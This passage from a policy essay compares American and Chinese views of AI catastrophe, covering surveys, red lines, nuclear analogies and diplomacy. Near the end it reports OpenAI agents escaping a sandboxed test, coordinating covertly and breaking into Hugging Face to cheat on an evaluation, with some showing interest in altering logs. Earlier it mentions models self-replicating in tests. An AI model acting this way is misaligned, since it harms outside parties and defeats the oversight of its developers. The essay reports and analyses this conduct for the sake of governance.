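| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The last row covers a wider range of outcomes, including a large fall in population and widespread misery. So the sceptics did not think AI was harmless, but they mostly expected trouble to come later, leaving people time to adapt. They also distrusted long arguments about events without precedent, whereas the worried group thought building something more intelligent than people was dangerous on the face of it. One of the best questions the two groups found for narrowing their disagreement was whether independent testers would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. They expected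 the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty.

The game in the previous section shows why such a gap matters. With the harm set at 20, the expected losses would be:

0.20 × 20 = 4, and 0.0012 × 20 = 0.024

Restraint requires an expected loss above 1 on both sides, so advisers from the two groups would recommend opposite policies. This comparison is rough because the participants estimated the total risk by 2100, not the extra risk from a race. Rosenberg and colleagues also chose participants because they disagreed, so the figures show how widely informed people can differ rather than the typical gap between them.

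None of these studies compares American and Chinese experts. In an earlier survey from 2016, Grace and colleagues found that researchers from Asia expected machines to match humans at every task within about 30 years, while those from North America expected it to take 74. That result is ten years old and is about timing rather than danger. There seems to be no published survey of how likely similar groups in both countries think a catastrophe is, so a comparison has to rely mainly on what people have written.

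### Western scenarios in Chinese

Chinese readers know some of the American scenarios well. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports a study of 61 mainland sources that discussed any of four Western essays. More than 20 covered *AI 2027*, and a similar number covered *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Another 13 discussed *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for an American "Manhattan Project" on AI. Only six discussed *Superintelligence Strategy*, which suggests that states could deter one another from building superintelligence. The two most popular essays probably reached over a million readers each.

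About 52 of the sources (85 percent) took no position on what they were reporting. This is good evidence that editors thought the scenarios worth presenting seriously, but it doesn't show that editors or readers believed them. One reader on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, plainly did believe them, and compared humanity to people in the back of a car discussing dinner while the front was already over a cliff.

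Far fewer of the sources, 43 percent or about 26, mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is a central theme of all four essays. The figure was 60 percent for coverage of *AI 2027* and 18 percent for coverage of Amodei's essay, which describes the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. One Chinese financial news service translated nearly all of Amodei's text but left out the paragraph that singled out the Party. A recruitment firm changed "CCP" to "large state entities". AI Frontiers attributes such changes mostly to editors' own caution, and partly to readers who find technology more interesting than geopolitics.

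Many Chinese readers have therefore read the ending of *AI 2027* without the events that lead to it. In the scenario, the machines get out of control largely because neither the United States nor China dares to fall behind the other. An American and a Chinese engineer could agree that the scenario is frightening, even though only the American has read that China steals the model. The omissions may still help, because they let a Chinese reader consider the danger without first having to defend China.

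The study concludes that unofficial dialogues can assume their participants know the basic Western ideas and move on to practical questions. This seems reasonable for people who follow technology closely but less certain for officials, since the only state-linked coverage came from one state-owned news outlet and one state-backed think tank.

### What the documents have in common

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American government and company documents in their original languages. Agreement between the two countries was strong on the risks that least resemble a catastrophe, which were unreliable systems and systems that tell users too little about how they work. It was moderate on bias, weak cybersecurity, systems that break down in unusual conditions, systems whose reasoning nobody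 can explain, and "dangerous capabilities". It was weak on privacy.

Both countries' documents mentioned chemical and biological weapons among AI's dangerous capabilities, but with some large differences. A Chinese standards committee added such weapons to a safety standard in 2024 and removed them from a later draft. A Chinese testing institute listed hazardous chemicals under illegal content, together with gambling and pornography. President Biden's executive order on AI focused instead on how much an AI system would help someone build a weapon, compared with what they could find on the internet. An official who pictures an AI system giving a forbidden answer and one who pictures a terrorist building a weapon may both support tests for "chemical risk", but they will want different tests.

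American documents contained far more discussion than Chinese ones of AI systems that act on their own, copy themselves or evade human control. However, Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents in April 2024, and 161 of the 189 American quotations came from the executive branch. Many of those came from an order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the Biden administration than about American views today.

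In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme dangers, and found Chinese experts describing an AI takeover in terms familiar to Americans who worry about one. Scientists at Peking University wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be catastrophic by default. Fang Binxing, who directs a network security centre in Guangzhou, imagined AI systems harming people to defend their own "right to survive". Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences suggested that a superintelligence might see humans the way humans see ants.

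Such statements show that some people in both countries picture an AI takeover. They don't show how common that view is, because Wasil and Durgin searched for people who held it and did not try to measure the whole debate. They also found a Chinese concern with no American equivalent. The same Chinese standard that warns about AI systems able to deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves also lists as a danger content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. Under the standard, companies should suspend a user who asks for prohibited content three times in a row.

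### From Geneva to *Qiushi*

These differences may have mattered when the two governments first held official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Singer (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls on chips. Singer concludes that the two sides had expected different conversations and that the meeting achieved little.

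The Geneva meeting fits the claim that talks need a shared idea of the danger, but it also has a simpler explanation. China wanted chips, the United States did not want to sell them, and a vivid image of catastrophe would not have removed that conflict. Six months earlier, both governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of misuse and of "unintended issues of control", yet their delegations still had little to say to each other. Singer's account is American, and a Chinese participant might describe the meeting differently.

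In September 2024, four months after Geneva, Chinese regulators published a safety framework that included their own description of loss of control. It said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A revised version in 2025 added a sudden leap in intelligence. An expert commentary on the regulator's website said that a new principle in the framework was meant to prevent threats to human survival. Version 3.0, published by October 2026, warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, according to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). So Chinese officials did picture an AI takeover soon after Geneva, although this may have been true of regulators and their technical advisers more than of diplomats.

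China's Ministry of State Security seems more worried about political and social stability than about human extinction. In September 2026, days after researchers at Anthropic had warned of extinction, the minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI that did not mention it. Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026) reports that Chen named six principal risks, including one to the security of China's political regime. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) describes his greatest concern as social stability, which deepfakes and influence operations could undermine, followed by cyber threats. AsiaOne adds that he named two American AI models as possible dangers to China's critical infrastructure, so his image of catastrophe is fairly concrete but includes American technology as part of the threat.

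Two months later, Qing Yuan (2026) went further than the minister in *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, an essay in the Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*. Qing Yuan wrote that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop unexpected goals and might even threaten human survival. Before this, the essay describes forged recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons that could escalate a conflict. Qing Yuan also wrote that no country can manage such risks alone.

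People disagree about how much this means. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. The Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" is also ambiguous, and some readers understand it more loosely as a burst of intelligence.

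*Qiushi* stood by the sentence, repeating the warning on 27 November in a summary on its website, *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026). But most of the original essay is about other problems, such as the gap between rich and poor countries and the "small circles" and export controls of unnamed states. A companion article, Qiushi's *Working Together to Build a Just and Reasonable Global AI Governance System* (2026), says that AI must always remain under human control. It then recommends beginning cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, which suggests that the author did not think extinction was the main danger.

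The regulators had described much the same scenario in 2024, but a leading Party journal now says the signs have already appeared. That makes it easier for a Chinese scientist to raise the subject with Americans, whatever the essay indicates about the leadership's plans.

### Is the disagreement mainly between the countries?

American views of AI catastrophe cover almost the whole range. Soares fears disaster whoever wins the race to superintelligence and wants an international halt, a kind of measure that Narayanan and Kapoor consider harmful. The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, sees the greatest risk of AI as China winning global dominance. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told the president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America "must win the AI war". *Red Lines*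 (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes advanced Chinese AI as a serious and growing threat to American security.

Chinese opinion also varies a good deal, even in official newspapers. Zeng Yi told the People's Daily (2026) that today's usual method of training AI to respect human values would probably fail with a superintelligence. He would rather go slightly slower and lay solid foundations for safety than lead humanity into a disaster it could not recover from. Yet in September the government rejected American calls to slow down. Li Daokui, a Tsinghua economist, is more hopeful about very capable AI. Li and Wu argue in *A Grand Global Collaboration* that humanity should treat AI as an emerging civilisation and learn to live with it.

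Chinese engineers may also worry about the wrong company winning. Liu Shengyu, who works at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, wrote in September 2026 that society might end up with either communism or a world like the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, in which a few corporations control most resources. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, reports that Liu especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu expected AI to match his own specialised work within a year, but kept going because other companies would build the same thing if he stopped. Many American engineers could say the same about their own jobs. Other Chinese commentators distrust the whole debate. Zhou (2026), in *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, describes the American warnings as a struggle over who gets to define danger and set the rules.

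Superintelligence probably gets less attention in China. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, told Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* that his country's AI community was more interested in useful applications than in when human-level AI would arrive or whether it would improve itself. That is changing. According to jacquesthibs, the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to train itself fully, and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". He has the impression that Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If he is right, they may expect very capable machines, as Americans do, but have a different picture of where that could lead.

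Disagreement over whether AI might escape human control is probably wider within each country than between the two. A worried scientist in Beijing has more in common with Soares than either has with the officials and investors at home who are trying to win the race. The countries differ more over who would cause the disaster. Chen and Liu fear American AI, while Andreessen and CNAS fear Chinese AI. As the game showed, fear of the other country's AI can outweigh fear of the race.

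This also limits what anyone can infer from agreement among scientists. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together people who are already worried, such as Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist. Their joint statements are good evidence that people on both sides can share a view, but poor evidence that it is typical of either country. Similarly, a meeting between Andreessen and a Chinese nationalist would not show that both countries want a race.

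### Agreeing on danger signs instead

The dialogues' early statements named dangers without describing a disaster. In 2023 the participants warned that uncontrolled AI development might pose "unacceptable risks to humanity". In Beijing in March 2024 they wrote that misuse and loss of control might bring catastrophe, or even threaten humanity's existence, "within our lifetimes". But the Beijing group also agreed on a list of "red lines", things that no AI system should do or be able to do:

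- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead its developers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other lines.

Someone who fears a takeover and someone who fears terrorists can both sign this list for their own reasons. It also leaves out which country will cause the disaster. In Venice in September 2024, Gardels records, the scientists added early-warning thresholds, which are levels of ability that suggest a model may be close to a red line. Models below a threshold would need only limited testing, while developers of models above it would have to make a detailed case that their system was safe. China Focus' *AI Governance Research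 as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) reports that the group turned to deception by AI systems at a later meeting in Shanghai. This was sensible, because a system that can deceive its testers makes the other warning signs unreliable.

A sceptic has a good reason to accept such a list. If he thinks that no AI system will ever copy itself against its owner's wishes, he should expect to give up almost nothing by promising to stop one that does. Two governments could therefore agree on what to do at a red line while disagreeing about whether anyone will reach it, whereas in the game they must first agree on a probability.

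It is hard to decide whether a system has crossed the line. Clark (2025) describes tests in which researchers told AI systems to replicate themselves without further help. Systems based on an American and a Chinese model both succeeded in some trials. They crossed the first red line if making copies without help is enough, but not if the system must also do so without an explicit human instruction. A government whose leading company would have to stop work will prefer the second interpretation. Such a finding may not persuade sceptics either, since participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study expected even a much stronger result on self-copying to move the two groups only slightly closer together.

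"Unduly" and "substantially" leave even more room for argument. A line that includes such words may weaken promises, much as uncertain thresholds did in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. Qiushi says countries draw ethical red lines in different places for autonomous weapons, deepfakes and the use of data, and warns that agreement in principle does not automatically produce compatible rules.

Shared definitions can remove some of this uncertainty. Brookings and Tsinghua have held twelve rounds of talks on AI since 2019. In 2024 they published a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of the same terms side by side, and they updated it in January 2026. China Focus considers the glossary's definitions more precise than either government's, although neither government has an established way to adopt them.

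Common tests would help more, because they can show whether both sides find the same warning signs. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the results similar to his company's. Clark's comparison was informal, but the same kind of evidence helped the scientists at Pugwash agree about fallout.

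## Can AI talks borrow the image of nuclear war?

American and Chinese experts may picture different AI catastrophes, but they all know roughly what a nuclear war would do. People who want talks on AI have used that knowledge in two ways. Some warn that AI could help cause a nuclear war, a disaster already familiar to both sides. Others compare AI itself to nuclear weapons, an analogy that needs a separate defence.

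### From a Tsinghua forum to Lima

The literal warning has had more diplomatic success. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

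Unofficial experts in the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua had agreed on the principle earlier. Two of the dialogue's founders described its origins in a public webinar, transcribed in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Chris Meserole, then at Brookings, had worried about an arms race in which each side copied the other's investments until they ended up in a war neither wanted. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua recalled a shared feeling, after a conference session in July 2019, that AI could threaten world peace. The group first met that October. Neither founder mentioned a particular disaster, so the dialogue seems to have begun with a fairly abstract concern.

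The participants created the vivid images themselves. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote imaginary crises for them to discuss. One of the first involved AI and the use of nuclear weapons. She had wondered whether the group was ready for it, and it was. She wrote the scenarios so that nobody could tell whether an accident had happened to China or the United States, and later exercises put Americans and Chinese on the same team. Sometimes the Chinese side proposed the scenarios, which gave the Americans an idea of what it feared most. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity scholar, remembered that nobody wanted events to get out of control and that nearly everyone kept insisting on a human in the loop.

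Before the early rounds, each side also wrote memos on how AI systems fail. Meserole thought these were among the most useful things the group did. A government that believes its rival doesn't understand these failures will expect the rival to deploy AI weapons hastily, and will be tempted to cut corners itself. The memos weakened that excuse for cutting corners by showing each side that the other knew the dangers.

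### Did the experts lay the groundwork?

In April 2024, seven months before Lima, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that both teams thought humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it. At the webinar, Colin Kahl, who led the American team, said the participants were proud that Biden and Xi had endorsed the principle. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helped pay for the talks, went further and attributed the progress on nuclear weapons to the joint glossary.

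Forrest's version doesn't fit the dates. The teams published the glossary in August 2024, but Sullivan (2026) writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the two governments negotiated for more than a year before Lima. So they must have started by the autumn of 2023.

The principle was also older. The United States, Britain and France had already promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, and in February 2023 the State Department included this promise in a draft declaration on military AI, as Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023) recounts. That November, a Hong Kong newspaper reported that Biden and Xi were about to pledge to keep AI out of the control of nuclear warheads. The Arms Control Association's *Underlying Challenges and Near-Term Opportunities for Engaging China* notes that the announcement did not happen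 as reported.

The wording is slight evidence that the experts influenced the leaders. The three Western allies had promised human involvement in "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, which would presumably cover a computer that tells a president whether missiles are on their way. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams agreed only about the final decision, and so did Biden and Xi. The leaders' negotiators may have taken this narrower version from the experts, but it may equally have been all they could agree on after a year of bargaining.

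Sullivan calls unofficial talks valuable but doesn't credit them with any part in the Lima agreement. He was describing his own achievement, so he may underrate other people's, just as Kahl may overrate his team's. R. David Edelman, another American participant, writes in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments can pick up ideas from such a dialogue or deny any connection with it. That is useful to governments but makes the dialogue's influence very hard to trace. The experts probably helped show each government what the other could accept. But without Chinese drafts or memos, nobody can say whether the leaders would have agreed on the same sentence if there had been no dialogue.

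### A familiar fear or a cheap promise?

The official talks in Geneva in May 2024 are the best evidence that a familiar disaster helps. About nine officials each from the American and Chinese sides met for seven hours, and both sides stressed that they wanted to prevent a nuclear war triggered by a computer, according to The Japan Times (2024). But *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that four people who attended said the Chinese had dismissed American fears of runaway AI as academic. The leaders' text from Lima shows a similar contrast. The American summary, reprinted in Blätter's *Dokumente zum Zeitgeschehen*, has one definite sentence about nuclear weapons, while the leaders say of AI risks in general only that they need to address them.

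Joe Wang, a former American official, had predicted this in 2023, when he told Breaking Defense that human control of nuclear weapons was "the lowest-hanging fruit" because even the craziest dictator could probably agree to it. The public had known the danger since the 1980s from films such as *WarGames*, in which a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war.

But Sullivan denies that any security agreement with China is easy to reach. Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so Beijing had to depart from Moscow's position to accept the Lima agreement. American diplomats had removed the nuclear passage from their declaration in 2023 because it was stopping other states from signing. When Sullivan announced the Lima agreement, a reporter reminded him that China had recently refused to endorse a similar text from Seoul. All these governments knew what a nuclear war was,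 but that knowledge did not make them quick to agree.

They also eventually agreed because the promise required them to give up little. Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026) points out that the agreement is not binding. A ruler who would never let a general launch missiles without permission hardly needs to imagine an apocalypse to refuse a machine the same power. Controls on runaway AI could require far greater concessions, and Sullivan thinks Chinese officials naturally suspect a trap when Americans propose limits on a capability. Because the danger discussed in Geneva was both familiar and easy to renounce, we can't tell from those talks which mattered more. My guess is that the two sides took up the subject because it was familiar, then agreed because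 they had little to give up.

The picture of a computer launching missiles may also be the wrong one. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, describes other ways AI could contribute to a nuclear war. It could leave commanders less time to think, or give them a list of responses that omits the peaceful ones. People under stress also tend to trust a machine over their own judgment, even when it gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Or an autonomous weapon could attack a site connected with nuclear forces and provoke retaliation. In all these cases a human could still make the final decision, so a nuclear war could happen even if both governments kept the Lima promise. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* identifies much the same main danger.

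Broader promises have the same problem. The American treasury secretary said that Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Kimball considers a "human in the loop" necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on what it means and have no way to hold one another to it.

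### The Rome Declaration

In July 2026 more than 200 people met at the papal estate of Castel Gandolfo to discuss AI and nuclear war together. Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026) counts 30 Nobel laureates and prize-winning organisations among them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind sent experts, according to Clarke (2026) in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. Pugwash helped organise the meeting, and its secretary general, Karen Hallberg, spoke of "another historic crossroads", according to Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War*.

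*Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), the Rome Declaration of the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, borrows the image in both ways. It calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into the command and launch of nuclear weapons, and for states to check whether AI could help someone interfere with their nuclear forces. It also says nobody should start fully automated self-improvement of AI without the means to monitor and halt it, and asks governments and companies to make a coordinated slowdown possible. A person could support these last two demands even if nuclear weapons did not exist.

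The declaration's preamble moves from one kind of borrowing to the other within a few lines. It says that the world missed its chance to avoid living under nuclear threat, and that AI presents "a similar danger". To explain the comparison, it cites AI in nuclear systems, but also mass unemployment, cyberattacks and information warfare. This range probably makes it easier for people with different worries to sign, but it gives the reader no specific disaster to picture.

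The Rome text ends by repeating Russell and Einstein's appeal to remember our humanity. But Russell and Einstein also explained how dust from nuclear explosions would rise, travel and fall on people far away, and the Rome text has no equivalent passage about AI. Its proposed treaty also depends heavily on what "reckless" means, since every government thinks its own integration of AI is careful.

### An analogy with nuclear winter

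The best-known use of the analogy is a one-sentence statement that hundreds of leading figures in AI signed in May 2023. They asked the world to prioritize reducing the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement doesn't describe how extinction would happen, so readers have to imagine it from two disasters they already know.

Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack (2024), in *Today's AI Threat*, think that comparing AI to a nuclear attack, whose immediate effects are sudden and extreme, encourages the wrong picture of AI's dangers. They consider the comparison a throwback to the early Cold War, before people understood nuclear danger more fully. They would rather compare AI with nuclear winter, whose harm would spread through climate and food systems in ways that are hard to predict. In their view, AI is already disrupting society in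 a similar way, as disinformation breeds distrust, algorithms polarise people and synthetic media weaken the sense of a shared reality.

They also warn that all-or-nothing thinking drove some of the most dangerous dynamics of the nuclear arms race. This could easily happen again. Partial measures look pointless if the only possible outcomes are safety and extinction, and when a race can end only in victory or annihilation, almost any risk taken to win it looks reasonable.

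Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack's alternative suits the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but not dangers such as an engineered epidemic, which would have a beginning and a death toll. They also wrote before AI agents had broken out of test environments, and their remark about commentators bracing for "machine overlords" now seems more dated than their warning. Nuclear winter is still an awkward model for gradual harm. Scientists disputed how much smoke a nuclear war would produce, but the war itself would have been unmistakable.

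The signatories could reply that they compared AI with nuclear war only as a priority and never said it would behave like a bomb. They also listed pandemics, which spread slowly and unpredictably, beside nuclear war. Cancer and heart disease can likewise both be public-health priorities even though they develop differently.

Hatz also defends the nuclear analogy more generally, arguing that much of its value doesn't depend on close similarity. It gives researchers concepts for describing a rivalry and examples of policies that failed, and it makes it acceptable to discuss ambitious proposals. The differences can be informative too, as with the permissive action link, an electronic lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, report that the Americans shared this technology with the Soviet Union, and quote a former White House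 official who wants an equivalent for AI that each country would be glad to see its competitor use. But research by Jeffrey Ding, which Hatz reviews, suggests that sharing more complex safety technology takes close technical cooperation and a great deal of trust, because each side may reveal secrets.

This argument defends the analogy well as a research tool but less well as a shared image, because a shared image has to resemble the danger closely enough for people to fear the right thing.

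### Where the resemblance fails

Unlike nuclear weapons, AI has not yet caused mass deaths. This is the most obvious difference between them, and Klyman and Piliero include it in their list. When Kurchatov wrote about hydrogen bombs in 1954, he could extrapolate from past explosions, but a researcher who fears an AI takeover has no comparable event to start from.

AI also does a great deal of good, often through the same system that could do harm. A model that helps chemists find drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Enriching uranium to bomb grade is a separate step that a power station doesn't need, although the boundary between peaceful and military nuclear use has been disputed too. Röhrlich points out that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were arguments about where peaceful use ended, and that states settled the boundary by negotiation. Still, a mushroom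 cloud shows none of the benefits of nuclear technology, whereas someone who uses AI every day at work will find it harder to see it as a bomb.

AI also has no clear moment of harm. Sullivan writes that the size of a nuclear explosion or the speed of a missile might vary, but "you basically knew what you were dealing with". AI experts disagree even about what they are dealing with. Two governments that had agreed to stop before the AI equivalent of a launch would still have to work out what that equivalent is.

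The last difference is whether a country that falls behind can catch up. The Soviet Union got the atomic bomb four years after the United States and could still build an arsenal that deterred an attack. Many people in American AI expect the first country with human-level AI to use it to build something better and leave its competitors behind for good. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, said in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* that this belief in a "winner-takes-all race" left almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. His colleague Scott Kennedy thinks the Chinese see several races instead of one.

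The nuclear analogy can lead people to the wrong conclusion if they believe that coming second would be a catastrophe. People associate the nuclear age with mutual destruction, but also with the physicists who hurried to build the bomb before Hitler could. An American official who hears that AI is like the bomb may want either to negotiate a treaty or to develop AI first.

Borrowing the image literally avoids some of these problems, because neither side gains from losing control of its own missiles. It also lets people who think the larger fears are far-fetched take part. At the webinar, Lu doubted that current methods would ever produce human-level AI, and Xiao described a fierce debate about this among Chinese experts. Both had still spent years discussing with Americans how AI might start a war.

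The image of nuclear war leaves out nearly everything that could go wrong with AI in peacetime. An AI takeover might begin inside a company, or an engineered epidemic might begin in a rented laboratory, without involving either government's missiles. The promise in Lima concerned weapons that the two states own and control. It does not limit what private companies may train, and they build most of the advanced AI models.

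## Has an AI accident supplied a shared image?

In July 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, lost control of hundreds of its AI agents. They escaped from a test that should have kept them off the internet and broke into another company's systems. People who feared loss of control now had a real event to point to, so 2026 is a useful case for judging whether an accident can give Americans and Chinese a shared image of catastrophe.

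### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts one of the world's largest collections of AI models. On 16 July it announced that an unusually automated attacker had spent a weekend moving through its internal systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, explains that the models were trying to cheat on a test OpenAI had given them of their skill in attacking software. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material that would help them score higher, so they broke in and took it. Hugging Face went to the police before it learned who was responsible.

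Later investigations found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had found a way to leave messages for one another, and had sent more than 70,000. Over 700 joined the attack. Some described themselves as a "swarm" or a "collective", according to OpenAI's own report. *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises that report and an analysis by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that at least a fifth of the agents studied showed signs of interest in altering records of their actions.

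The damage was limited. ChinaTechNews' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that the agents reached internal data and login credentials but that, according to OpenAI, they compromised no customer data. Booth points out that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. No law obliged OpenAI to disclose the incident. The AI incident reporting laws that California and New York have passed cover only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

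Many people called the break-in a warning shot, including OpenAI in its report of 26 August. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs a company that tests models for deception, asked what to expect from much more powerful models if nobody could contain this one. Others thought this gave the machines too much credit. Cris Thomas, a security specialist, argued that people had designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and let it run after the warning signs appeared. Heidy Khlaaf, who has audited the safety of high-risk systems such as those in nuclear power plants, said the test environment had never been truly sealed. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that a few cynics accused OpenAI of raising a false alarm to impress the world with its technology.

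An OpenAI employee told Booth that similar things had been happening inside the company for a while. By April, an Anthropic researcher eating lunch in a park had received an unexpected email from a model that had gained access it was not meant to have. So the break-in was new mainly because it had a victim outside the company, which meant the public heard about it.

### The talks came first

The order of events in 2026 is awkward for anyone who thinks that the accident brought the two governments together:

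- 7 April: Anthropic announces that its model Claude Mythos has found unknown flaws in software and that it will not release the model to the public.
- 13–15 May: Trump visits Beijing, where he and Xi agree to start official talks on AI.
- 16–21 July: Hugging Face reports the break-in and OpenAI admits responsibility.
- Early September: Anthropic insiders publicly warn about the dangers of AI. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* (2026) connects their warnings with the break-in.
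- 12 September: Dario Amodei of Anthropic publishes an essay that calls for a slowdown.
- 14 September: Trump calls fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press.
- 20 September: The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, meets the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent says that the United States has proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents.
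- Late September: Trump and Xi meet in Washington but reach no formal agreement on AI, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, report.
- November: Trump says, according to Reuters, that he does not mind guardrails if they do not leave the United States far behind China. Bessent says that Trump and Xi have agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

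Two months before the break-in, Trump and Xi had already agreed to talk, so something else must have prompted them. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model the turning point. Anthropic shared the model only with selected organisations, which could use it to repair their own systems before anyone attacked them. By July, 150 organisations in 15 countries had access, but none was Chinese, and Amodei had turned down a request from a Chinese think tank.

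The two governments seem to have drawn related but different conclusions. Semafor reports that Bessent said on American television that the talks would develop best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". He was picturing criminals or terrorists with powerful models. Lizzi Lee, an expert on the Chinese economy, writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Beijing at first dismissed Mythos as American hype or a pretext for keeping Chinese users out. It then began to worry that American companies would develop such tools and deny them to China, leaving Chinese telephone networks and other infrastructure exposed.

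Officials on both sides could therefore picture an AI system breaking into computers that their own country relied on. That is closer to a shared image than anything their delegations had in Geneva in 2024. But they disagreed about the likely attacker, and Beijing counted the Americans among the candidates. As with nuclear winter, the image came before any disaster had occurred. It came from a demonstration of what Mythos could do.

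Fear was probably not the only motive. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a former American official recalls that Beijing gave the Biden administration a "cold shoulder" when it first proposed AI talks. The Chinese later agreed because other countries expected the two powers to show leadership, and because they saw little downside in talking. Both reasons still applied in May 2026. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the summit produced no joint statement on AI, no specific project and no rules, so talking committed neither side to much.

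### How the Chinese press explained the accident

Xi Jinping warned of "loss of control" over AI in a speech at a Shanghai conference that ran from 17 to 20 July, just before OpenAI's disclosure. Rebecca Arcesati, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, says in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this was his first known mention of the risk in AI specifically. But he had used the phrase in January about future technologies in general, so the break-in probably does not explain the warning. Arcesati also thinks it unclear whether he meant what Western safety researchers mean. Xiaomeng Lu, another contributor, attributes the change of tone to Chinese models now being close to the best in the world. The Chinese government may find the danger easier to imagine now that its own companies could cause it.

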